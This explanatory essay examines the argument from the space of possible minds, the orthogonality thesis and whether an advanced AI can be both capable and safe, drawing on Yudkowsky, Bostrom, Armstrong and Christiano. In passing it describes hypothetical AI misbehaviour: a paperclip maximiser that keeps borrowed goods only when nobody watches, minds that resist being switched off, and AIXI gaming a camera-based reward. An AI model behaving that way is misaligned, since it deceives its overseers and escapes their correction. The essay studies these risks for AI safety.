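# Arguing from the Space of Possible Minds That Safe Advanced AI Is Possible

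## What the argument from possible minds says

In the philosophy of artificial intelligence (AI), the argument from possible minds is that human minds are a small part of the minds that could exist, so almost any property that one can describe without contradiction probably belongs to some possible mind. Writers on AI safety use it to argue that some possible mind is probably both much more capable than people and safe, meaning that it does not cause catastrophic harm to people. The same reasoning applies to whether some possible mind would regard a given act as morally right.

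People on opposite sides of the debate over AI risk rely on this argument. Those who expect safe AI to be hard to build use it to argue that intelligent machines won't necessarily be kind, while more hopeful people use it to argue that they won't necessarily be hostile. Both claims can be true, which suggests that the argument proves less than either side might want.

A *mind design* is a full specification of how a mind works. It could be a program, or a neural network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the code that runs them. The *space of possible minds* is the set of all mind designs. Other names for it are "mind design space" and "minds-in-general".

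### The argument in steps

1. A mind's design fixes what the mind is like: how it reasons, what it wants and how it responds to a given situation.
2. Possible designs differ from one another far more than human brains do.
3. A claim about every AI is therefore doubtful, because a single odd design refutes it. A claim about at least one AI is easy to satisfy, because a single odd design makes it true.
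4. So even if most designs have some unwelcome property, there may be a special design that lacks it.

Step 1 treats minds as software. In *The Universe of Minds* (2014), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy holds that if materialism is true, an accurate software simulation of a human mind is possible. Human and artificial minds would then both belong to the class of programs that show intelligence when run. Two minds with the same initial blueprint still differ once they have learned different things, as identical twins do, so a full specification has to include what a mind has learned as well as how it began. Someone who rejects materialism can reject this step for humans and still accept it for AI systems, which are already programs.

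The usual source for step 2 is *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* (Yudkowsky, 2008), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer on the risks of AI. The essay maps possible minds, with all human beings inside a tiny dot. Around the dot are minds that are smarter than people but still recognisably persons, then whatever such minds might grow into, and then everything else. Humans are close together on the map because they belong to one sexually reproducing species and share a brain architecture. To illustrate how firmly evolution preserves working parts, Yudkowsky cites ATP synthase, a rotating molecular machine that is nearly identical in animals, plants and bacteria. Two AI designs need not share any such inheritance, and he suggests that they could differ more than a person differs from a petunia.

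In a comment on *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, Phil Goetz accepted that the space is very large but called the ATP synthase argument invalid. Things that share a building block can still be very different. Every English document contains the word "the", but that does not make *Hamlet* resemble a restaurant menu. This is a fair objection to the illustration, but it does little to weaken the argument, since step 2 needs only the claim that programs can vary much more than human brains do.

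Another reader raised a potentially more damaging objection, that minds may grow more alike as they become more capable. The reader suggested that any general intelligence needs curiosity, for example, and that repeated dealings between social creatures tend to reward cooperation. If minds do converge in this way, much of the variety in the space of possible minds would lie among those too weak to matter for safety. The reader offered only intuitions, so this is a possibility to examine but not yet a reason to reject step 2.

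Step 3 is the main point of the 2008 essay. Yudkowsky imagines all the minds that a trillion bits or fewer can specify, and observes that a claim about all of them has two to the trillionth power chances to be false, while a claim about at least one of them has as many chances to be true. Whether that count proves anything is a separate question. He concludes that the space contains a mind with "almost any kind of logically consistent property you care to imagine". He also anticipates that someone might defend a claim about all minds by declaring that anything behaving too strangely is "by definition" not a mind. That would keep the claim true but make it useless to anyone who has to deal with the machine, whatever they call it.

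The last step comes from a page on the reference site Arbital. *Mind design space is wide* repeats the contrast between claims about all AIs and claims about at least one, then suggests that when a property people dislike usually holds, "we can maybe find some special case of a mind design" without it. For instance, even if most highly capable minds would resist being switched off, by step 4 there may still be one that would not. But such a design may not exist, and if it does, people may not be able to find it.

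### Where the argument came from

The phrase "space of possible minds" is older than the argument. *The Space of Possible Minds* (Shanahan, 2018) credits it to the British philosopher Aaron Sloman, whose paper "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds" appeared in 1984. Shanahan's version of the space includes extraterrestrial minds, minds that could have evolved but never did, and every AI that people might build. In Yampolskiy's summary, Sloman wanted researchers first to survey what different minds can do and then to explain the differences by studying virtual machines, which exist as running software. He expected the space to have many sharp breaks, rather than being a smooth continuum or a simple division between things with minds and things without.

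This was a research programme in cognitive science. More than two decades later, Sloman's *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness* still argued that people who discuss consciousness go wrong by looking only at adult humans. It said they should compare many designs, along with the requirements each design meets. Sloman wrote that the space of artificial designs is even larger than the biological one, "because less constrained". This is the claim in step 2, but Sloman used it to recommend a way of studying minds, not to predict how an AI would treat people.

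Yudkowsky (2001) turned the argument towards safety in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a book-length text on how to design an AI that benefits people and does not harm them. The text argues against anthropomorphism, the habit of expecting human traits in things that are not human. A human who is punched in the nose hits back, or makes a visible effort not to. Yudkowsky suggests that a young AI might only note that a fist has hit its nose and decide to stand somewhere else next time. The urge to retaliate is a complex mechanism that natural selection built over a long period, and such mechanisms do not appear in source code on their own.

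Yudkowsky then reproduces a conversation he says he keeps having. An unnamed "Somebody" objects that an AI will discover retaliation anyway, because it is sometimes useful. Yudkowsky agrees, but says the AI would retaliate only when doing so served the goals it already had. Somebody then argues that the AI will give itself an instinct to retaliate, because an instinct is quicker than working the answer out each time. Yudkowsky replies that a fast machine would save almost no time by doing this and would lose the ability to tell when retaliation is a bad idea. He does allow, in a footnote, that a fairly stupid AI might retrieve "punch back" from its memories of human literature. This exception looks larger now than in 2001, because today's language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing.

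The 2008 essay makes the same complaint more generally. Yudkowsky calls "What will Artificial Intelligences be like?" a trick question because it assumes that AIs form a natural class, as humans do. People who think they can answer it have usually imagined themselves in the machine's place. Sometimes they assume the AI would do what they would do. At other times they picture the AI doing something they would refuse to do, and conclude from their own reasons for refusing that no such mind could exist. The habit works well enough with other people. *Mind design space*, an entry on LessWrong, the discussion site where much of this debate took place, lists what one can safely assume about a random human, such as that they feel happiness and anger, can see and hear, and have a language. Humans have these traits because of the pressures that shaped their ancestors, and a random AI need not have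 been through anything similar.

The 2001 text presents this as a reason for hope. It argues that evolution added selfishness to minds, so a designer can leave it out and has no need to suppress it. Yudkowsky called the absence of such built-in human drives "one of the only reasons why Friendliness is possible at all". *Singin' the Android Blues*, published in the magazine First Things, starts from the same premise but reaches the opposite conclusion. It quotes Yudkowsky on how vast the space of possible minds is and argues that trying to design a benevolent one within it is astonishing hubris. Both conclusions go beyond the premise, since benevolence may be hard to put in even if selfishness can be left out, and a vast space is not necessarily hard to search.

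### Some, all and most

Distinguishing three kinds of claim clears up much of the confusion. An *existence claim* is a claim that at least one possible mind has a given property. A *universal claim* is a claim that every possible mind has it, or that none does. A *typicality claim* is a claim that most minds have it, or that most minds made in a certain way do.

A toy example shows how they differ. Suppose that a mind design consists of three yes/no choices: whether the mind plans far ahead, whether it regards keeping promises as moral, and whether it accepts correction from people. These choices give eight possible designs.

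| Design | Plans far ahead | Regards keeping promises as moral | Accepts correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | yes | no |
| C | yes | no | yes |
| D | yes | no | no |
| E | no | yes | yes |
| F | no | yes | no |
| G | no | no | yes |
| H | no | no | no |

Only design A has all three traits. The existence claim "some design has all three" is therefore true, and the universal claim "no design has all three" is false. "Every design has all three" and "most designs have all three" are also false, because the other seven designs each lack at least one trait. Proving that A exists refutes the claim that the combination is impossible, but it doesn't establish anything about the other seven.

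The figure of one in eight also doesn't determine how often A will turn up in practice. Someone who picks a design blindly gets A one time in eight on average, while a builder who wants A and can set all three choices gets it every time. If a workshop sets each choice independently and gets a "yes" nine times in ten, about 73 per cent of its minds will be of design A (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The definition of a typicality claim therefore has to mention how the minds are made.

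People often slide from a claim about what is possible to a claim about what is likely. The economist Bryan Caplan (2016) pointed out an example in a list of statements by Yudkowsky, one of which was that AIs are "not automatically nice". Caplan agreed, since no creature or group is automatically nice, humanity included. But he argued that to conclude that unfriendly AI is a critical problem, one needs the different premise that AIs have "a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice". Yudkowsky's statement denies only that all AIs would be nice, whereas Caplan's premise is about likelihood. Caplan also objected to the word "possibility" in a statement on how fast AI might improve, and on that point Yudkowsky conceded in the comments that "only probabilities matter". Hopeful uses of the argument have to meet the same standard, because the possibility of a safe mind doesn't show that advanced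 AI is likely to be safe.

*Artificial Fun* (2016), a paper on which activities different minds might enjoy, infers what most possible minds are like from the size of the space they occupy. It argues that most possible minds are more intelligent than human ones because human minds can perform only a limited number of the possible cognitive algorithms. This does not follow, because a mind outside the human range could just as well be less intelligent. Yampolskiy, on whom the paper relies for the claim that there are infinitely many minds, describes a construction that suggests the opposite. Adding a delay of one nanosecond, two nanoseconds, and so on after each step of any mind's computation produces infinitely many minds slower than the original.

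Existence claims can also fail, even in a very large space. In the example of the eight designs, planning far ahead might exclude accepting correction, perhaps because any mind that plans far enough ahead sees correction as an obstacle to its plans. Designs A and C would then be impossible. None of the remaining six designs has all three traits, so the existence claim would no longer be true.

Making the space bigger does not solve this problem. Adding ten more yes/no choices that are independent of the first three turns the six designs into 6,144, but still none has all three traits. Yampolskiy proves that there are infinitely many minds by taking a mind with a favourite number and repeatedly copying it, raising the number by one each time. If the first mind refuses correction and only the number changes, every copy refuses correction too.

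A reader's comment on the 2008 essay gave a real example of this kind. No mind of any size can predict, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop, which is a famous result in the theory of computation. The reader argued that counting designs works when a property corresponds to a single bit of the specification, but is unconvincing when the property depends on many parts working together. The toy example simply assumed that "plans far ahead" and "accepts correction" were single choices. In an actual mind, each would depend on many parts, and we would have to find out whether the two are compatible.

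The argument therefore leaves open four questions about AI that is both safe and more capable than people. Does something rule out that combination, as the added rule ruled out design A? If not, how common is it among possible minds? Do the methods that people actually use to make AI systems produce such an AI, given that nobody sets the traits of a trained network one by one? And if they did, could anyone tell it apart from a dangerous one that behaves well while people are watching?

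## How a mind with a given goal is shown to be possible

People have argued in two ways that some possible mind has a given goal. One is to count the possible minds and assume that at least one of so many must have it. The other is to describe a mind that has the goal, which takes longer but proves far more if the description is good.

### Counting the designs

The count treats minds as software. Every program is a string of ones and zeros, and Yampolskiy notes that such a string is also a whole number in binary, so each mind has its own number. In principle, one could produce every mind by checking each whole number in turn and keeping those that encode minds. The check is hard because Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, shows that no general method can tell from a program's code whether the program will behave in a given way. Yampolskiy suggests getting around this by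 putting a time limit on each check.

There are roughly two to the trillionth power strings of up to a trillion bits, and *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* treats each one as a "chance" for an existence claim to be true. Not every string encodes a mind, so this total is an upper limit on the number of minds of that size. One Arbital page makes the same argument with a billion yes/no design choices, and another, *Orthogonality Thesis*, makes it with a million bits. All three reach the same conclusion from vastly different totals, which suggests that the conclusion depends little on the size of the number.

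The word "chance" brings to mind a lottery. If designs were lottery tickets, the argument would be very strong. Suppose that each design has some property with probability p, independently of all the others. Among N designs, the probability that none has the property is

(1 − p)^N

If p is one in a thousand and there are 10,000 designs, the probability that none has the property is about 0.000045, or one in 22,000. With two to the trillionth power designs, p can be tiny. Suppose a design has the property only if a particular billion of its bits all take the right values. Then p is one divided by two to the billionth power, but the expected number of designs with the property is still two to the power of 999 billion, and the probability that none has it is practically zero.

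A design's code determines what it will do with a given input, so whether any design has a given property is a question of logic rather than chance. The halting problem shows that having many candidates may not help. Suppose a program H could correctly determine, for every program, whether that program eventually stops. Someone could then write a second program, D, that runs H on D itself and does the opposite of what H predicts. D would run forever if H predicted that it would stop, and stop if H predicted that it would run forever. H would be wrong about D either way, so no such H exists. The proof works for an H of any length, so it rules out every candidate.

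One could reply that "chance" only expresses our uncertainty about what the designs are like. That is a reasonable way to use the word, but then the designs are no longer independent, because a hidden contradiction would rule them all out together. Let q be the probability that there is such a contradiction, and suppose that the designs behave like independent draws if there isn't. The probability that no design has the property is now

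q + (1 − q)(1 − p)^N

Increasing N, the number of possible minds, shrinks the second term toward zero but does not change q. Someone who thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that far-sighted planning rules out accepting correction should still think so after learning how many possible minds there are.

Many of the designs also behave identically. Suppose a mind's program is a billion bits long, and 999 billion bits that the program never reads are added to it. Those unused bits can be filled in two to the power of 999 billion ways, all of which give a mind that behaves exactly like the original. Yampolskiy's minds with ever larger favourite numbers do differ from one another, but only in that trivial respect.

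The 2008 essay limits its claim to "logically consistent" properties, which makes the claim defensible. But to use it, we first have to find out whether the property is consistent, which is the hard part, and the size of the space doesn't help us do that.

Arbital's page on orthogonality acknowledges the weakness. It calls the count "an exceptionally generic sort of argument" that would work equally well for any property, and considers whether it proves too much. By the same reasoning, some possible minds believe that 2 + 2 = 5. Such minds may be possible, but we might expect them to be weak, to have other defects, or to be very unlikely to arise. A sceptic could say the same of minds that want only paperclips, the standard example of a pointless goal in this literature. In a comment on the page, one reader compared the count to arguing that some whole number must have two different prime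 factorisations "because there are so many integers", although none of the infinitely many whole numbers does.

The same reader gave an example closer to the subject, an agent with circular preferences that would rather have an apple than a pear, a pear than a plum, and a plum than an apple. Anyone could take all its money by charging it a penny for each swap. The count of possible minds supports the existence of enormously powerful agents with circular preferences as well as it supports anything else, but the defenders of orthogonality this reader had spoken to did not believe in them. A reply on the page accepts that treating the count as the whole argument would prove "much too much", but defends it as a corrective for people who approach AI by asking what this strange new species will want.

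The count can therefore move the burden of proof. Anyone who claims that no AI could care about paperclips needs a reason that applies to every design, and "I can't imagine wanting that" describes only one design, the speaker's own. But the count doesn't show that some highly capable AI could care about paperclips, so that claim needs separate support.

### The orthogonality thesis

A construction gives a reason to think a mind is possible by describing how it would work. The best-developed attempts concern goals and support the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that an agent could combine more or less any level of intelligence with more or less any final goal. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake rather than as a means to something else. The name comes from geometry: if intelligence and final goals are the perpendicular axes of a graph, nearly every point on it represents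 a possible agent.

The thesis comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which is narrower than what people often mean by being reasonable. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday. Bostrom takes no position on whether this man is irrational. The man could still be intelligent in Bostrom's sense, for example by being brilliant at scheduling every painful appointment for a Tuesday.

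Bostrom allows for some "weak constraints". A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. He adds in a footnote that the thesis concerns logical possibility. It does not imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligent agent a particular goal, such as respect for human beings, even if we already knew how to make it intelligent.

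Arbital supports the thesis with a story about aliens who offer us a million dollars for every paperclip we make. We would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of them. We would estimate how many paperclips each plan would produce and look for the plan that produced the most, and we would remember to eat while we worked. All of this is a matter of getting the facts right. An agent that got the facts right as well as we do, and acted on them, would be very good at making paperclips even if nobody paid it.

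The page gives two versions of the conclusion. In the weak form, an agent that wants paperclips exists somewhere in the space of possible minds. In the strong form, that agent need not be twisted or inefficient, because wanting paperclips adds no difficulty beyond that of making them. The strong form doesn't cover goals that we couldn't pursue even for money, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd.

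This is better than the count because it identifies what the agent would have to work out and points to people who can work it out. But the people in the story make paperclips for money and still have all their ordinary human motives, so someone might suspect that a mind with no motive except paperclips would lose some of the abilities that make people effective.

Formal models partly close this gap. Researchers can define mathematical agents that choose whichever action scores best on a *utility function*, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome. They can choose any such rule without changing the rest of the formula. The simplest of these agents cannot modify themselves, so it remains possible that self-reflection would push every agent towards the same goal. Arbital points to later work on agents that can reason about themselves and still keep whatever goal they started with. As of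 early 2017, the computing time for these agents grew roughly as a double exponential. A problem of size ten would take something like 2^(2^10) steps, a number with 309 digits.

No computer will ever run such an agent. But an opponent of orthogonality now has to claim that people could make these methods efficient for an agent that protects living things but not for one that makes paperclips. The models also show how pursuing paperclips differs from believing false arithmetic. We have designs that work with any utility function, but according to Arbital, no known design is otherwise effective and works with any answer to 2 + 2.

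### Armstrong's argument

Stuart Armstrong, who was a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, gives a fuller defence in *General Purpose Intelligence*. He says that the thesis "taken literally, is false", so he excludes two sorts of goal.

He leaves out goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be much less efficient or wanting to impress people who would like it to be less efficient. Another example is an agent that wants to prove the Gödel statement of the more intelligent being it could become. A Gödel statement is, roughly, a true statement that a given reasoner cannot prove, so every gain in intelligence would give this agent a new target. He also leaves out goals that are too complex to hold. If a goal takes five planets' worth of material to write down, or twenty years to consult, no agent could act on it sensibly.

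After the exclusions, the claim is that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other final goal. This includes goals that are impossible to achieve. An agent could try to disprove a basic rule of logic, for example, though it would fail. Armstrong doesn't argue separately for less intelligent agents, because one can always make an agent less intelligent.

His first step uses AIXI, a mathematical ideal that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter developed. AIXI considers every program that could have produced its observations so far, gives more weight to the shorter ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, because that would require solving the halting problem, but computable approximations exist. *i dream of aixi*, an essay on LessWrong, describes AIXI as a brute-force method that becomes available only as computing power approaches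 infinity.

Armstrong pairs each measurable goal with a signal that rewards an agent only when the world is as the goal requires. AIXI, an ideal agent, maximises any reward signal by the same method, so the same extremely capable agent can serve any measurable goal. His second ideal agent is an unlimited computer outside the universe that predicts the future and advises an obedient helper inside the universe.

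Neither of these could exist in our world, so Armstrong adds a thought experiment. Suppose an agent like AIXI, with its impossible resources, had to design a realistic AI that would pursue the same goal. It would find the most effective design that physics allows. If this imaginary designer succeeds, the AI it designs could really exist.

Much depends on that "if", because the ideal designer will find the best realistic agent for a goal, but that agent might still be poor at achieving it. We also have no description of the agent except as the output of an imaginary search, whereas Hutter constructed AIXI by writing down its formula.

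Armstrong supports this step by listing what a person who denies the thesis must accept. There would have to be some goal G for which all of the following are true:

1. No efficient algorithm with goal G can exist in the real world.
2. A being with goal G and unlimited intelligence, time and resources would fail to design one.
3. A highly motivated human society would fail to design one, even with a million years and great knowledge of AI.
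4. A wealthy human society that badly wanted to achieve G could not do so.
5. No alien society could do so either.
6. No pattern of rewards could train a highly efficient agent to pursue G.
7. No evolutionary or environmental pressure could produce such an agent.

He finds all of these "extraordinarily strong claims to make", and the fourth in particular contrary to what we know of human nature.

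The list is less decisive than it looks. As Armstrong says, the later items all follow from the first, so they are not seven separate difficulties. The items are also all true for some tasks. If G is the goal of correctly determining which programs halt, no algorithm achieves it, an unlimited designer could not produce one, and a million years would not help. So the list cannot show that a goal is harmless to intelligence when we have no idea whether some undiscovered result rules out combining the two.

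Item 4 is the most useful because we have evidence about it. Human societies have organised themselves around many different aims and pursued them competently. Armstrong suggests that a society that finds G pointless could be motivated by a powerful being that promises it great rewards for success and destruction for failure. This resembles Arbital's story about the aliens and has the same limitation, since a threatened society pursues G as a means of survival.

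### Agents that people could build

An agent may be possible even if nobody could build it. Armstrong treats whether we could build such agents as a separate question and answers it more cautiously. He writes that his results "cannot be considered to 'prove' the thesis for agents we could build", although he thinks they make it more likely. For these agents he defends only the weaker claim that high intelligence constrains final goals very little.

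An earlier draft, *General purpose intelligence*, made the bolder claim that if people could build human-level AI at all, they could build it with more or less any final goal. It also stated a more modest aim at the start, which was to get people who assume that a smart enough AI would discover the right morality to argue for that view.

For AI at the human level, the simplest evidence is the variety of human goals. People have been saints, serial killers, firefighters and conceptual artists. A working digital copy of a person's brain would have that person's goals, so an AI could have any goal that a human has ever had. Armstrong suggests builders could then make those goals more extreme, for example by rewarding the copy of a saint for ever more saintly behaviour. He also imagines taking a charity worker devoted to saving distant strangers and replacing "saving lives" with "maximising the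 number of paperclips", though he admits this idea is more speculative.

Another method starts from the fact that people will do almost anything at gunpoint, whether filling in forms, solving equations or walking dogs, and that the threat does not make them less intelligent. Armstrong proposes building a similar threat into a single AI. One part measures progress towards G and threatens to erase the other part, which cares above all about survival and so uses all its ability to pursue G. The threatening part can be quite stupid, as long as it can measure that progress. The AI as a whole therefore pursues G, whatever the threatened part wants for itself.

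Armstrong considers the thesis most vulnerable for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. People would have to create such an AI through some process, such as directed evolution or an AI repeatedly improving itself, and that process might not be able to produce every goal. He distinguishes two ways this could happen. Under *convergence*, every superintelligence that people could make would end up with one of a small set of goals. Under *incompleteness*, large categories of goals would be out of reach, but many others would remain possible.

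Armstrong has a good argument against convergence on one particular goal. The builders will want the AI to keep the goal they chose, and an AI that is improving itself will want to keep its present goal, because changing it would make that goal less likely to be achieved. For convergence to happen, all these efforts would have to fail, including those of builders who expected it. When a reader of the draft suggested that the philosophical ability an AI needs for self-improvement might also lead it to one particular goal, Armstrong replied that he meant to show convergence to be very unlikely, not impossible.

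The argument is weaker against incompleteness, as he acknowledges, because it is more plausible that a few kinds of goal are out of reach than that nearly all are. This matters for hopeful uses of the thesis, since the unreachable goals could be the ones that are good for people. In that case the thesis would not be reassuring, even if nearly every other goal were available to builders.

Armstrong's remaining arguments combine systems. An *oracle* is a superintelligence that accurately answers questions about what would happen if someone took a given action. If a human-level AI with goal G can ask an oracle about each of its options, the pair will act like a superintelligence with goal G. This seems sound, provided that someone can build an oracle whose own goals do not affect its answers. Armstrong also describes a stranger trick. A kind AI might agree to serve G for one day in exchange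 for some great good afterwards. Its owners could switch it off at the end of the day, withhold the promised good, and start again the next morning with a fresh copy. He allows that tricks like this may or may not work, but argues that anyone who denies that a superintelligence could have goal G has to believe that every such trick would fail.

The draft included a section, missing from the published paper, on how the thesis would change over time. Armstrong expected it to narrow as people learned how AI systems work. He thought it would have "pretty much collapsed" in practice by just before the first advanced AI, because the likely outcome would be an AI with particular goals, either the ones its designers wanted or specific mistakes. The published version makes a related point, describing the thesis as mainly a warning to designers that intelligence alone does not guarantee good goals.

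### Does every mind have a place to put a goal?

AIXI and the agents with utility functions all have a separate part that specifies the goal. That part can be changed without changing anything else, so orthogonality is true of them by design. Critics object that this assumes what the argument needs to prove. Human beings and neural networks have no such part. In the discussion of Armstrong's draft, one reader doubted that humans have goals in this sense at all, rather than habits of behaviour and vague values that they express in words.

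This objection fails against an existence claim, because a single design with a slot is enough to establish it, even if other designs lack one. Armstrong agrees that orthogonality is trivial for agents with slots, which is why he goes on to the brain copies, the gun and the oracle. Bostrom suggests that the thesis could hold even for a system so alien that nothing in it resembles a belief or a desire, provided someone could build it to pursue any given final goal. But whether anyone could build such a system that way is what is in dispute.

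The objection does succeed against a common misuse of the thesis. Yampolskiy lists minds with no final goals and minds whose goals change at random, and these belong to the same space as the paperclip maker. In the comments on *orthogonality is expensive*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader remarked that the thesis is trivially true if it means only that an AI with a specified goal is physically possible. On that reading, it would not show that all goals are equally likely, or that advanced AI will have goals at all. How trained networks come to have anything like a goal is a separate, empirical question.

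A more technical objection led Armstrong to change his paper. In the draft, he said that AIXI could take any utility function. A reader replied that this was false because AIXI can only maximise a reward that arrives through its senses. It has no fixed picture of the world in which to find the things a goal refers to. If we wanted it to create diamonds and rewarded it when a camera saw them, a photograph of diamonds in front of the lens would earn the same reward. Armstrong accepted the correction. In the published version he refers only to "measurable" goals and reward signals and, in a footnote, sets aside the difficulties of measuring a goal.

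The change leaves a gap in the step that uses AIXI, because many of the goals that matter are not about the agent's own senses. Wanting people to be safe is different from wanting a sensor to register that they are. Arbital concedes that AIXI's computable version would be hard to adapt to a goal like making diamonds. It replies that the thesis is only that at least one possible agent has a given goal, and that AIXI's limits don't apply to every agent. Armstrong's example of a charity worker supports this reply. The worker cares about strangers without ever meeting them or wanting to, so at least one kind of mind, at the human level of ability, has goals that reach beyond what it can sense.

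Even if a mind has the right kind of slot for a goal, someone still has to specify the goal. Bostrom thinks it would be easier to build an AI that counts grains of sand or makes paperclips than one with human-like values. One reader of the 2008 essay took the opposite view, arguing that an AI could learn what humans value by studying the process that created it, while "paperclip" depends on a mass of cultural detail. When someone suggested giving the AI a shape to copy, the first reader replied that an AI has no built-in grasp of shape or material either. Another commenter then offered a recipe in English, which began with a wire ten centimetres long and one millimetre thick. Neither side presented a working specification, and much work remains before an AI could be given "more or less any goal".

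Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, commented on the Arbital page that agents with unlimited computing power probably are orthogonal, but that nothing follows from this about efficiency. A real agent has limited resources, and some goals may take more of them to pursue than others. For example, an agent may have to spend effort stopping its own internal processes from multiplying for their own sake, while one that simply wants to spread could skip this. Or the most useful learning methods may naturally optimise what an agent senses, so that directing them at anything else uses a constant share of its resources.

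Yudkowsky had given the thesis a 99 per cent chance of being true, and was willing to call it true if a paperclip maker could think 95 per cent as efficiently as any other agent with the same resources. Christiano thought 99 per cent was far too confident even if the standard were only 50 per cent efficiency. He did not think a small loss of efficiency would be a disaster. In a rough model of two projects competing to take over the world, he estimated that one with a 5 per cent disadvantage in productivity would still win about 48 per cent of the time.

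It also seemed to Christiano that if orthogonality failed, "human values" were much more likely than paperclips to be the goal ruled out. Arbital reports that he sees a significant chance, though not the most likely case, that powerful and realistic AI systems can keep only some goals stable, and that goals friendly to humans may not be among them. On his view, most of the plausible ways for the thesis to fail are bad news, whereas people often treat doubts about it as good news because they think intelligence would then bring kindness.

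The reader who raised circular preferences also complained that the thesis tends to be either true and useless or useful and implausible. If "any goal" means any goal that a powerful agent can have, the thesis is a tautology. If it means any goal that our present understanding has not yet excluded, the thesis is probably false, since later discoveries are likely to exclude more. The reader wanted people to work out where the limits are. The reply was that the arguments that depend on orthogonality still hold without circular preferences, because a paperclip maker and a friendly AI should both still be possible. Arbital's argument for the paperclip maker is the story about the aliens. The page extends the story to niceness, but only to the extent that a person offered a billion dollars to be nice could say what being nice would involve.

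## Minds that regard something as moral and minds that do not

Someone who is nice only because of a billion-dollar offer knows what niceness involves but may not care about it. The phrase "regards something as moral" can hide the same difference, because it has at least four meanings:

- The mind can predict what people would call moral.
- The mind itself judges the thing to be moral.
- That judgement moves the mind to act, at least a little.
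- The mind is right about what is moral.

Suppose two AI systems have each borrowed a tonne of steel wire and promised to return it on Friday. One of them judges that it ought to keep its promises and acts accordingly. The other is a *paperclip maximiser*, whose only final goal is for as many paperclips as possible to exist. It also predicts our moral verdicts perfectly. If we ask either system what people would think of a borrower who kept the wire, it will say that they would call this wrong and explain why as well as we could.

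On Friday, the promise keeper returns the wire because it said it would. The paperclip maximiser also returns its wire, because keeping it would make a million paperclips but a reputation for theft would mean two million fewer over the next few years. The two systems behave alike until a week when nobody would notice a theft. Then the paperclip maximiser keeps the wire, though it still correctly predicts that we would call this wrong.

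The existence claim covers prediction, judgement and motivation. We can establish it without counting possible minds, because plenty of people can predict what others will say about promises, believe that they ought to keep their own, and keep them even when doing so is to their disadvantage. If there is a fact about whether one ought to keep promises, then some possible minds are right about it and others are wrong, but we can't work out which are right just from knowing that both kinds exist.

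Prediction is the easiest of the four to test, but success at it is not strong evidence of the others. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes asking a chatbot to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, and then asking whether it would consider giving every living person tumours to speed up the research. The chatbot immediately refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence against the old worry that a powerful AI would be too literal-minded to see what was wrong with such a plan. It is much weaker evidence about what the chatbot would do, because the paperclip maximiser would give the same answer. The paper also points out that a system that wanted to disempower people would gain little by telling us so.

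*SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) tests language models on moral decisions from science fiction. It reports that a model understood the ethics and human intentions in a paperclip scenario, and suggests that this challenges the orthogonality thesis. But the thesis is about what an agent pursues, and an agent can understand ethics without pursuing ethical goals. Even a model that sincerely cared about ethics would not be a counterexample, since the thesis allows intelligent minds to have good goals as well as bad ones.

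### Could an argument persuade every mind?

If some argument for keeping promises would persuade every possible mind, the paperclip maximiser could not remain indifferent after hearing it. In *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, Yudkowsky denies that any such argument exists. He begins with the count of two to the trillionth power designs, which has the weaknesses described earlier, but then gives a construction that doesn't depend on the count.

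Any mind that accepts an argument is a physical system, so something physical happens in it when it does. Yudkowsky imagines a transistor that outputs +3 volts at the moment of agreement. We could build a nearly identical mind with a trapdoor under that transistor, from which a little grey man climbs out at that moment and sets the output to −3 volts, so the mind doesn't agree. We built the grey man into this mind, but a person who thinks the argument would persuade it anyway has to believe in something like a little blue woman, whom nobody built in, climbing out of nowhere to stop him. Yudkowsky concludes that "compulsion is not a property of arguments" but of the minds that process them.

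Yudkowsky argues that nothing in an AI is separate from its code. He rejects the intuition that every mind contains a reasonable core apart from its programming, which would let an AI look over its code, find parts of it unreasonable and decline to follow them. Programmers can design an AI to review its own code, and he thinks this may be a good idea, but they also create the part that does the reviewing, and it will apply whatever standards they gave it.

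The same goes for reasoning about evidence. Suppose that someone draws four red balls and one white ball from a barrel. A common rule, due to the mathematician Laplace, estimates the probability that the next ball will be red as

(red balls so far + 1) / (balls so far + 2) = 5/7

Another mind could see the same five balls, update its beliefs by the same laws of probability, and arrive at 2/7 because it began with different assumptions about the barrel. Yudkowsky argues that a perfectly neutral reasoner could not settle the disagreement, because a mind stripped of all assumptions is a rock and draws no conclusions.

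The grey man construction easily yields a mind that rejects any given argument, but it doesn't show that the mind would also be highly capable. The grey man guarantees only that the altered mind withholds its agreement at one moment. To reject an idea lastingly, the mind would need him to appear wherever the idea mattered. For example, a mind that refused to accept that 7 × 8 = 56 would keep making arithmetic errors, and if it corrected for this every time, we might doubt that it really rejected the result.

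The arguments for orthogonality help to fill this gap in the case of morality. The paperclip maximiser has no moral motive, so it doesn't need a grey man to interrupt one. Armstrong's constructions, if they work, describe how such a mind could be highly capable.

Yudkowsky wants to discourage two hopes about AI. One is that nobody needs to program a great moral principle into AI, because any sufficiently advanced AI must discover and obey it. The other, which he says he held when he was younger, is that an AI created without human constraints would become virtuous by itself, perhaps in a way its makers had never thought of. His argument shows that neither outcome is guaranteed, but not that either is unlikely for the AI systems people will build.

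### The same reasoning in the other direction

The trapdoor also works on a mind that rejects an argument. If the paperclip maximiser's transistor outputs −3 volts in response to an argument for keeping promises, we can install a little man who sets the output to +3 volts. So for any moral view that a mind can represent, some possible mind agrees with it and another does not. This is true of both admirable and monstrous views, however good or bad the arguments for them are.

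We have to settle how common moral minds are without relying on the trapdoor. One mind can have many altered versions, and the alterations make the design longer, so the minds that agree and the minds that don't needn't pair off evenly or be equal in number.

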